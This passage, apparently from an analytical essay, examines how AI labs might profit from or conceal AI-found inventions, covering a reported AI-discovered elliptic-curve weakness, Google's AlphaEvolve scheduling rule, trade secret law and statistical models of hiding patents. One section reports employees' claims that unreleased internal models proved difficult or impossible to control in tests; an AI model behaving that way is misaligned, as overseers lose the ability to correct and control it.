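| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not an immediate threat to the public | Move their own systems by mid-2027 |

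The two American texts are compatible when read closely, although The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The agencies denied that the threat was both immediate and widespread, and Valsorda noted that it could still be immediate for a few valuable targets if an attack were very expensive. Whitehouse's comments fit this reading, since he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain "the domain of national security".

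The NSA was also addressing a different audience, people who guard military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades. It warned them that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The name of a spy in one of those messages may still be valuable in ten years, when a bank customer's password recorded today will probably be useless.

The gap between the companies' plans and Britain's is harder to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC left its 2030 date unchanged. The companies can move faster than a hospital because they control most of their own software, and they have more reason to because foreign governments would like to steal their models. They also know exactly what they found. Outsiders should probably give more weight to the costly preparations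 than to the reassuring words, at least for systems that a foreign government would want to attack.

### Whether the NSA already knew

The history of DES led some people to wonder whether AI had rediscovered something the NSA had known for years. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, bases the case on the agency's past behaviour. In 2015 the NSA removed P-256 from its approved list, keeping only larger elliptic curves. It restored RSA, which it had been phasing out, without demanding a comparable increase in strength. It also advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum systems. Wang argues that quantum computers can't explain these changes, because they would threaten RSA too, and that the agency must have been worried about elliptic curves specifically.

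The pattern is suggestive, but it also has an ordinary explanation. The NSA said at the time that old systems were lasting longer than it had planned, and that suppliers should not pay for two changes in quick succession. Whitehouse also called the discovery new. He might not have known what the NSA knew, although the two countries' agencies share a great deal. Soghoian thinks only people with access to classified information can answer the question.

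Outsiders have already misread one of the NSA's choices about the same curves. The agency supplied the numbers used to generate P-256 and its relatives for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the numbers to an ordinary random number generator seeded from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The suspicion had some basis, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had put backdoors into other standards. But the NSA explains so little that many of its choices look odd, and most of them probably have ordinary causes.

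### Time to repair, or the right to know

The argument for withholding the details is similar to the one for reporting a software flaw privately, but the repair takes much longer than the usual 90 days. Replacing a kind of cryptography means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and industrial equipment, and Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some protections are built into equipment for its whole working life. Publishing a method before these changes are made would help attackers more than defenders, because most defenders only need to know what to install.

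Even an incomplete warning helps rivals. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the company hearing a rumour that others had succeeded. If a foreign laboratory learns that AI has found a weakness, it knows that a search is worth the money, and if it also learned the name of the algorithm, it would know where to search. Secrecy therefore gives defenders less time than it would have in the 1970s, and that time started running out when the NSA issued its warning. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

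One argument for disclosure is that without it, someone who runs a hospital's network can't tell whether the hospital depends on an affected system, how much an attack would cost or whether to postpone other urgent work. Soghoian compares the likely result to the Y2K effort, which repaired date errors in computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He warns that rushed changes could shut down important systems. An operator who replaces the wrong thing first may cause an outage and gain no extra protection.

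Secrecy also prevents independent checking. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it, and they judge a reported weakness by having many people examine it too. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised not to share them and would lose access to further information if they did. The companies defend their testing by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. That is a reason to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't settle who should be told about them.

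A compromise would be to name the affected systems and say roughly what resources an attack requires, while keeping the attack method secret. The NSA's guidance came close to this by listing cryptographic methods to replace and acceptable stopgaps, so an operator with expert staff could start work. Attackers with their own experts could use the same hints. Mostly small operators and the public were left guessing, so withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to justify than withholding the attack method. The strongest objection is that the experts might have guessed wrong, in which case naming the systems would still help an attacker.

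The American government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws or keep them for its own use. Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. In this case the companies and the government decided between themselves what to tell everyone else.

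## AI-found improvements used inside Google: profit from a trade secret

A company that uses an invention in its own operations can profit from it while keeping it secret, whereas GCHQ earned nothing from its secret encryption methods. In May 2025 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. Google had already been using one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, a rule for dividing work among computers, in its data centres for more than a year.

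### How AlphaEvolve found a better scheduling rule

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the system works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. It selects a program from its database, along with some earlier versions to serve as inspiration.
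2. It gives these programs and their scores to a language model, which suggests changes to the code.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it with the engineer's test.
4. It adds the new program and its score to the database.

Bad suggestions do little harm because the test rejects them. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a slower, more capable one occasionally supplies better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. The method works only where a computer can score the results, so it suits mathematics and software but not problems that need experiments by hand.

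In Google's data centres, a program called Borg decides which computer should run each job. A computer that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs even if most of its processors are idle, so their capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that would waste less. The one it found gives each available computer a score,

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the computer's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg generally picks the computer with the highest score.

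Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. On a computer with 8 cores and 32 GB free, it would take half of each, for a score of −3. On a computer with 40 cores and 20 GB free, it would take a tenth of the cores and four-fifths of the memory, for a score of about −9. The rule favours the first computer, because the job would leave the second with 36 free cores and only 4 GB of memory.

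Google tested the rule in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then introduced it everywhere. It recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (14 May 2025), describes the rule as having been "in production for over a year", so Google must have introduced it by May 2024.

Google does not publish the total cost of its computing. If it were $50 billion a year, 0.7% would be $350 million, and the seven lines of code would have saved Google at least that much before the announcement. If it were $20 billion, the figure would be $140 million. Both figures are slightly too high, because a processor uses more electricity once it has work to do.

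### What outsiders could have noticed

Customers would not have noticed the rule, since a search gives the same results whichever computer handles it. Nor could anyone have spotted the saving in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The assumed saving was 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on data centres, rose by more than 60%, from about $32 billion in 2023 to $52.5 billion in 2024, which would have hidden a 0.7% saving.

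A leader could hide much larger gains this way. Twenty independent improvements of the same size would together cut computing costs by about 13%, since 0.993²⁰ ≈ 0.87. On the same assumption, that would save roughly $6.5 billion a year. Analysts might notice that Google's computing had become more efficient, but better chips and ordinary engineering could also explain that.

The one public clue was an earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, published in December 2023, which also combined a language model with an automatic test. It was tested on problems including how to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and assigning jobs to computers is a more complicated version of that problem. A rival's engineers could have guessed that Google would try the method in its data centres, but they could not have known whether it had worked.

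Even now, the rule is poor evidence of a lead over rivals. Google compared it with its own previous rule, not with Amazon's or Microsoft's, and either company might have had something as good without announcing it.

### What Google disclosed later

According to the 2025 announcement, AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It simplified a circuit in an upcoming Google chip as well, although Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard design software independently found the same improvement.

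A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a task that used to take people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and helped shrink the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another scheduling method, already running on Borg, which predicts when jobs will end so that whole computers become free at once. The 2026 announcement gave no starting dates for its improvements, so outsiders can't calculate how long Google kept them secret.

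By then Google had a reason to talk about its savings, because it was selling the tool. In December 2025, Anant Nawalgaria, a Google product manager, announced a private preview for outside customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the general release in July and listed customers' results. The payments company Klarna, for example, had tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose these examples for a sales announcement, so they are probably better than average. Customers can also keep their discoveries secret, so some of the hidden inventions may now belong to companies other than Google.

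Disclosure also helped imitators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), appeared in October, five months after Google announced AlphaEvolve, and matched or beat its published results on five of nine benchmark problems. CodeEvolve's developers knew from Google's paper what to build and which scores to beat. If Google had announced AlphaEvolve when it introduced the scheduling rule, these systems might have appeared a year earlier.

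### Which inventions can earn money unseen

How long an invention can earn money in secret depends mostly on what its owner has to hand over to customers or regulators.

| Invention | What outsiders can examine | Can it earn money in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| A process used in-house, such as a scheduling rule | Only the finished product or service | Yes, possibly for years |
| A cheaper way to run an AI model | The model's price and speed | Yes, though a low price may be a clue |
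| Software on the owner's servers | What the software does, but not its code | Partly, since rivals can imitate what it does |
| A machine that customers buy | The whole machine, which they can take apart | Usually not for long after it goes on sale |
| A new drug | Its ingredients, which the maker must disclose to a regulator | No |

Companies' own accounts fit this pattern. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and asked what share of their recent inventions each form of protection had worked for. Secrecy and getting to market first each worked for just over half of new products, and secrecy was clearly the most effective protection for new processes. Patents were less effective than secrecy or getting to market first for both products and processes. They were more useful for drugs and medical equipment,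 where they protected more than half of new products.

The survey also asked about the last invention each laboratory chose not to patent. For 24% of respondents, the main reason was that a patent would disclose too much, and for about as many it was that rivals could legally design around it. Secrecy also seemed to have become more important. Cohen and colleagues could compare 33 industries with a 1983 survey. Secrecy ranked among the two best ways to protect a new product in none of them in 1983, but in 24 by 1994.

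The two surveys used different scales, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Cohen and colleagues also counted inventions without weighing their value, and a company's few patents might protect most of its profits. Japanese managers who answered the same questions, however, rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

The economist Petra Moser studied inventions from before modern industrial laboratories existed. Her *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005) uses the catalogues of the 1851 London and 1876 Philadelphia exhibitions, which list nearly 15,000 inventions, many of them unpatented. Inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on a few industries where patents mattered less, such as scientific instruments. Her *Innovation without Patents* (2012) reports that about 11% of the British exhibits in 1851 had patents. Chemical inventors began to patent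 more often after advances in chemical analysis made it easier for rivals to work out what a product contained.

These catalogues probably understate how common secrecy was, because an inventor who wanted to hide an invention completely would not have exhibited it. The chemical example may also apply to AI. If AI makes products easier to reverse-engineer, inventors will have more reason to patent them, and inventions that never leave the owner's premises will become more attractive by comparison.

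### Little patents and big secrets

Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, use a mathematical model to explain why companies might hide their most important inventions. Two companies make the same product, and one privately discovers a cheaper way to make it. That company decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal. Its rival can copy whatever it reveals. If the method is patented, a rival that copies it can expect to pay damages averaging a fraction g of its sales revenue. Both companies then decide how much to produce.

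Revealing part of the method lowers the rival's costs, but it also shows the rival that the inventor's costs are much lower than its own. The rival will then produce less, which leaves more of the market to the inventor.

Suppose both companies start with a cost of $50 a unit, the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units they sell, and g is 10%. Solving the model's equations gives three ranges.

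| Inventor's new cost | Inventor's choice | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| $45 to $50 | Patents the method and reveals all of it | Keeps its old method, since copying would save less than the expected damages |
| $27 to $45 | Patents the method and reveals part of it | Copies that part and risks damages, which work like a licence fee |
| Below $27 | Does not patent, and keeps more of the method secret | Uses whatever the inventor reveals for free |

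An inventor whose cost fell to $10 would reveal enough to lower its rival's cost to about $29 if it patented, but only to about $36 if it didn't. With an invention that large, the inventor earns so much from its cost advantage that the expected damages aren't worth the extra disclosure. But it still reveals something to look strong. Anton and Yao suggest this as one reason Ford let journalists describe its new assembly line in detail between 1913 and 1915.

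According to *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023), the model provides a theoretical basis for two well-known findings, that companies patent only some of their inventions and that they usually consider secrecy more effective than patents. If the model is right, patent counts will tend to include a leader's small inventions and miss its largest ones. OpenAI's few patents are consistent with this, although a company might also file few because it doesn't think they are worth the trouble.

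The result depends heavily on g. If the expected damages are more than a third of the rival's revenue, the inventor patents even its largest inventions. If they are 1%, the boundaries in the example move to about $49.50 and $47, and the inventor doesn't patent anything that cuts its costs by more than about 6%. g would be very low for a rule used inside a rival's data centre, because Google would be unlikely to discover that someone had copied it.

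Even with g at 1%, patenting is the better choice in the model for a saving as small as 0.7%, but Google used its rule in secret for a year. The difference may arise because the model also assumes that a patent costs nothing to obtain. In practice, a company has to pay lawyers and disclose its method publicly, so a patent it can't enforce seems not worth getting. Google might also have filed a patent application that had not yet been published.

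The most important assumption for AI is that the rival does no research of its own. Anton and Yao argue that a company still wouldn't reveal everything if its rival could invent too, but they leave the full analysis to others. In AI, rivals are doing the same research with similar tools. OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other. A head start that short would make secrecy much less valuable, but it would not necessarily make patents more attractive, since getting one takes about two years. The company might do best to use the invention as fast as it could.

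The model also assumes that the inventor already makes the product. An AI company that discovered a better battery would have no factory where it could use the discovery secretly. It could spend years building one, or it could license or sell the invention, which would mean telling at least one other company. A leader can most easily profit in secret from inventions that improve what it already does, such as running data centres and training AI.

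### The legal price of secrecy

Trade secret protection is easy to obtain. As *Secrecy and Patents* explains, the information does not have to be inventive, so even a list of failed experiments could qualify. But the law does not protect the owner if someone else discovers the secret independently or works it out by taking a product apart. A patent can stop even a rival who made the invention independently.

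If Amazon's engineers had found the same scheduling rule on their own, they could have used it, published it or perhaps patented it. Anton and Yao mention the danger of a rival's patent for American companies, but Congress reduced that danger in 2011. A company can now generally defend itself against such a patent if it had used the invention commercially in the United States for at least a year before the patent's owner applied. Google could therefore probably have kept using its rule, but it could not have stopped Amazon from using it too.

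A company that keeps an invention secret can also lose its right to patent it. American law gives inventors a year to apply after they first put an invention on sale, and the sale counts even if the invention stays secret. In *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019), a drug company had agreed to supply another firm with an anti-nausea medicine while keeping the dose confidential, and applied for a patent nearly two years later. The Supreme Court ruled that the agreement had put the invention on sale, so the patent was invalid.

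An appeals court applied the same principle to manufacturing in *Celanese v. ITC* (2024). Celanese had used a secret process to make an artificial sweetener, and customers could not have discovered the process from the product. But the company had sold the sweetener for more than a year before applying to patent the process, and the court held that those sales invalidated the patents.

Google's rule differs slightly from both cases because Google sold computing services, not a product made with the rule. But in 1946 an appeals court also denied a patent to an inventor who had profited for too long from a secret process. Unless Google applied early, it had probably lost its right to an American patent by the time it announced the rule.

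These decisions set a rough limit on how long an outsider should wait for a patent application to appear. If a company has one year from an invention's first commercial use to apply, and the patent office publishes the application 18 months later, it should appear within about 30 months of that first use. The main exception is an applicant who asks the American office not to publish before grant. After 30 months, a missing application suggests that the owner has chosen secrecy, although it could also mean that there was no invention.

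### Delayed papers and internal models

AI companies also hold back research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. The scheduling rule stayed secret for longer, at least a year.

A company can also keep the model itself private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people told her about the debate. Both companies had models far more capable than their public ones, and these had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training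 new ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may have been more willing to talk than satisfied ones. Still, with so many people talking, neither company could have hidden that it had stronger models, even if how they worked stayed secret.

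Mills also describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their best models to themselves but sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would have no access to the models but could still count the inventions, which would be a more useful indicator than they are now.

Companies are under pressure to show results to customers, investors and recruits. Anton and Yao note that a company may have to reveal part of an invention to attract customers or finance, and that its competitors are likely to hear about it too. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it has shareholders to inform as well as private backers. Recruits want evidence that they would be joining the leading laboratory, which a secret project can't easily offer.

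Google could resist these pressures more easily than most companies. Its advertising business paid for the research, and the scheduling rule saved money whether or not anyone heard about it. A startup that spent $5 billion a year on computing would save only $35 million a year from the same 0.7% improvement. If it was trying to raise billions more, telling investors about the saving might be worth more than the saving itself.

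## How much a slow release of inventions can hide

A company with hundreds of new inventions can release only as many as would look normal and keep the rest for later. How long this works depends on how closely outsiders watch and how soon other people make the same inventions.

### A company with 500 inventions a year

Suppose a company normally files 100 patent applications a year, each for a different invention. If the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is the square root of its average, here 10. An observer who raises the alarm at three standard deviations above the average would do so at 130 applications. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 440 years, so someone watching 1,000 such companies would get about two false alarms a year.

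AI now raises the company's output to 500 inventions a year, and the company files 125 patent applications. No alarm goes off, and the other 375 inventions stay hidden.

Other people will find some of them anyway. If they rediscover each hidden invention at a constant rate of 15% a year, the chance that someone finds a particular one within a year is

1 − e^(−0.15) ≈ 13.9%.

Others would therefore find about 52 of the 375, or one a week, within a year of the company discovering them. The company would still have the other 323 to itself.

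The observer can do better by adding up several years. Two normal years would produce 200 applications with a standard deviation of about 14, which puts the alarm at 243. The company would have filed 250. To stay unnoticed over n years, it has to average less than about 100 + 30/√n applications a year, which is 121 over two years and 115 over four. But this test assumes that the baseline stays at 100. A company growing by 15% a year would file 247 applications in two years and set off the same alarm.

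Real counts also tend to vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. American drug approvals vary about one and a half times as much, and one company's patent filings can vary much more if it changes its policy. With a standard deviation of 30, the alarm would go off at 190, so the company could file 185 applications and hide only 315 inventions. Others would find about 44 of those within a year. The company could file 85 extra applications instead of 25 without setting off the alarm, so it would give up less to look normal.

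Hidden inventions are also hard to release later. Suppose the AI produced its 375 extra inventions in a single year, and the company then filed 25 of them a year on top of its usual 100. Filing them all would take 15 years if nobody else rediscovered any. At a 15% rediscovery rate, the stock would run out after about eight years, when the company would have filed 196 of the inventions and others would have found the remaining 179 first.

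### How often other people find the same thing

The 15% is the least certain number in this example. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that independent rediscovery was normal in science. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough researchers turn to the problem. He and a colleague examined 264 cases of multiple discovery in detail, but these can't show how often rediscovery happens, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Merton also pointed out that historians usually don't know how many others worked on a problem without solving it.

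Most studies that let us estimate the rate of independent discovery find a low one. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would end that way. Patent disputes suggest even less overlap. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about one for every 5,000 patents. Clancy also estimates, from applications that examiners rejected because the invention wasn't new, that at most 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over a decade.

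The best data come from structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers upload each finished structure to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to find teams that had completed the same work without knowing about each other. A rival published first in 2.9% of cases, and in about 8% of a higher-profile group. When Hill and Stein asked researchers how likely this was for a very promising project, the average guess was 27%.

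If the wait lasts four months and the risk is constant, a 2.9% risk over the wait equals about 8% a year, and an 8% risk over the wait equals about 22% a year. An assumption of 15% a year falls between these annual figures, but it would be much too high if the risk were 2–3% over the one or two years a whole project takes, as Clancy treats it.

Data on software security flaws support the 15% figure more closely. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in its data had more than one discoverer. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones in the most recent years.

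AI seems to have made such duplicates much more common. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux operating system, as saying that his group had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day. Every day, different people reported the same bug, which he said had never happened before. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, also saw independent groups using language models report the same flaw before it became public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing program Samba more than once.

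These duplicates may not tell us much about a company with an unreleased model. Linux creator Linus Torvalds attributes them to "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. The leading company would have a tool that nobody else could use. But its rivals have unreleased models too, and *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

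The company would lose many more inventions by waiting if others rediscovered them faster. If others found a third of its 375 hidden inventions within a year, it would lose 125. If they found a third of the remainder every three months, it would lose about 301 over the year.

Isolation could prolong a lead. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities during the Cold War, so discoveries on one side could remain unknown on the other for decades. One American struggled with a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had studied similar problems extensively. An AI that explored subjects its owner's rivals ignored might give the owner a similarly long head start.

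### Hiding the inventions nobody else is looking for

An average rate also hides large differences between inventions. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of discoveries that several people had made independently. In all four, a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. Clancy's explanation is that more people compete to find ideas they expect to be important. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to go unfound for decades.

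A company could take advantage of this. Suppose 100 of its 500 inventions are obvious targets with a rediscovery rate of 60% a year, and the other 400 have a rate of 3.75%, so the average is still 15%. If the company files all 100 obvious ones and 25 of the others, it hides 375 as before, but other people rediscover only about 14 of them within a year.

| Case | Filed | Hidden | Found by others within a year |
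|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 125 | 375 | 52 |
| Noisier baseline | 185 | 315 | 44 |
| Others find a third in a year | 125 | 375 | 125 |
| Others find a third every three months | 125 | 375 | 301 |
| Company files the obvious inventions first | 125 | 375 | 14 |

The last case requires the company to know which inventions its rivals are likely to make. It would probably predict correctly for famous problems but be wrong about many other inventions.

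### When holding an invention back pays

To see when secrecy is worthwhile, compare releasing an invention today with holding it back for a year. Releasing it brings in a profit L from sales and licences during that year, and a further value V from having been first. Holding it back brings in a gain G from secrecy, but the company keeps V only if nobody overtakes it. If p is the chance that somebody does, holding back is better when

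G + (1 − p)V > L + V,

which simplifies to

G > L + pV.

The gain from secrecy has to exceed the lost sales plus the expected cost of being overtaken.

L is close to zero for an improvement to a company's own data centres, because the company never had anything to sell, so even a small gain from secrecy can be enough to justify keeping it secret. For a drug or a machine, L may be most of what the invention is worth.

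Part of G comes from not helping competitors. Hill and Stein found that biologists who learned of a rival's structure before finishing their own were more likely to use a technique that borrows from a known structure. The rest comes from keeping the lead secret, and this part depends on how many inventions the company releases in total. Hiding one invention achieves little if the company releases the other 374, so it has to compare the gain and cost of hiding all 375.

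Suppose each invention would earn $1 million in its first year, and being first is worth another $10 million. At the original rediscovery rate, hiding 375 inventions for a year costs about $900 million. The cost rises to $1.6 billion if others rediscover a third of them in the year, and to $3.4 billion if they rediscover a third of those still hidden every three months. A company might pay any of these amounts if it expected its lead to decide who dominated the AI industry, but probably not if it only wanted to avoid awkward questions from regulators.

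For scientific papers, V is smaller than researchers tend to think. Hill and Stein found that the losing team's papers received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, while the researchers they surveyed expected 59% fewer. The gap was close to zero when the two papers came out within a month of each other and about 50% when the second came out eight months later. Reputation also helped, as a prominent laboratory beaten by a lesser-known one still received 54% of the two papers' combined citations.

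A famous AI company could keep finished papers ready and publish each one as soon as a rival announced the same result. It would lose little credit, unlike GCHQ, which stayed silent for two decades after academics had published the same ideas. Outsiders might become suspicious if the company kept publishing long, polished papers within days of rivals' announcements.

This would not work for patents, because the rival would have filed first and the company might not learn of the application for 18 months.

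### Partners, subsidiaries and human inventors

The company could also release everything by having partners file some of the inventions under their own names. If 15 partners each normally filed 100 applications a year, each could add 25 of the hidden inventions and file 125. The company would file another 125 inventions itself, making all 500 public, and all 16 firms would stay below the alarm threshold of 130.

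Subsidiaries would hide the source of the inventions less well than independent partners, because company accounts and business registers often show who owns a subsidiary. But independent partners would know where the inventions came from, and each additional partner could leak that information. Partners would also have to pay for the inventions unless the AI company gave them away, and large payments to it from businesses that had all suddenly become more inventive would be a clue.

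Crediting human teams takes less effort, since American law already requires a human inventor and doesn't require applicants to explain how they had the idea. If the company has 200 researchers, filing 125 applications would raise the rate from 0.5 per researcher to 0.6, while filing all 500 would raise it to 2.5. The company could lower the rate by listing more people on each application, but naming people who contributed nothing could put the patents at risk.

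### What outsiders could still notice

Spreading inventions over several owners doesn't change the total number of applications in a field. If the 16 firms are the only ones working in a field, its normal total is 1,600 applications, with a standard deviation of 40. The new total of 2,000 would be ten standard deviations above normal, even though no single firm stood out. An observer would know that something had happened in the field but not who was behind it.

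The leader could avoid this by spreading its inventions over many fields as well. In a field with 5,000 applications a year, 25 more would be within the ordinary variation. But the leader would then need partners in many industries. Totals are also of little use in a field that is already booming, as generative AI was when its patent families doubled in 2025.

If the company files the inventions itself, their breadth may reveal its AI lead. For example, its 200 researchers might always have patented in ten technical fields, while this year's 125 applications covered 50 fields. The number of applications would look normal, but few research teams of that size have expertise in so many subjects. As with apps, an observer would first have to rule out acquisitions and a campaign like SoftBank's.

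The company could release inventions only in its usual ten fields, but it has the least reason to hide the others. If it has no business that could use them, hiding them only conceals its lead, and the lost licence income may be large.

Quality is the hardest thing to disguise if the company files its best work. Suppose the value of its inventions follows a normal distribution and it files the top quarter, 125 out of 500. The average filed invention would then be about 1.27 standard deviations better than before. With 125 applications, chance would usually move that average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A good measure of quality would therefore reveal the change at once, even though the number of applications rose too little to set off the alarm.

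Good measures of quality are slow, however. Li and colleagues use the disruption index,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a work but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A work with counts of 40, 10 and 50 would score 0.3, which suggests that it has partly replaced what came before. Only about 2% of the papers in their data scored above 0.21. If a company's patents were ordinary, two or three of its 125 would reach the top 2% on a comparable measure, and 15 would be almost impossible by chance. But citations take years to accumulate, so an observer might have to settle for the cruder measure of how many applications the company also files abroad.

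Rising quality can also have an innocent cause, such as a smaller legal budget that makes a company drop its weaker applications. A determined leader could keep the quality of its filings steady by filing a random selection of its inventions, or even its worst. But it would then be holding back its best inventions, which would lose it the most sales and which rivals are most likely to be working on too.
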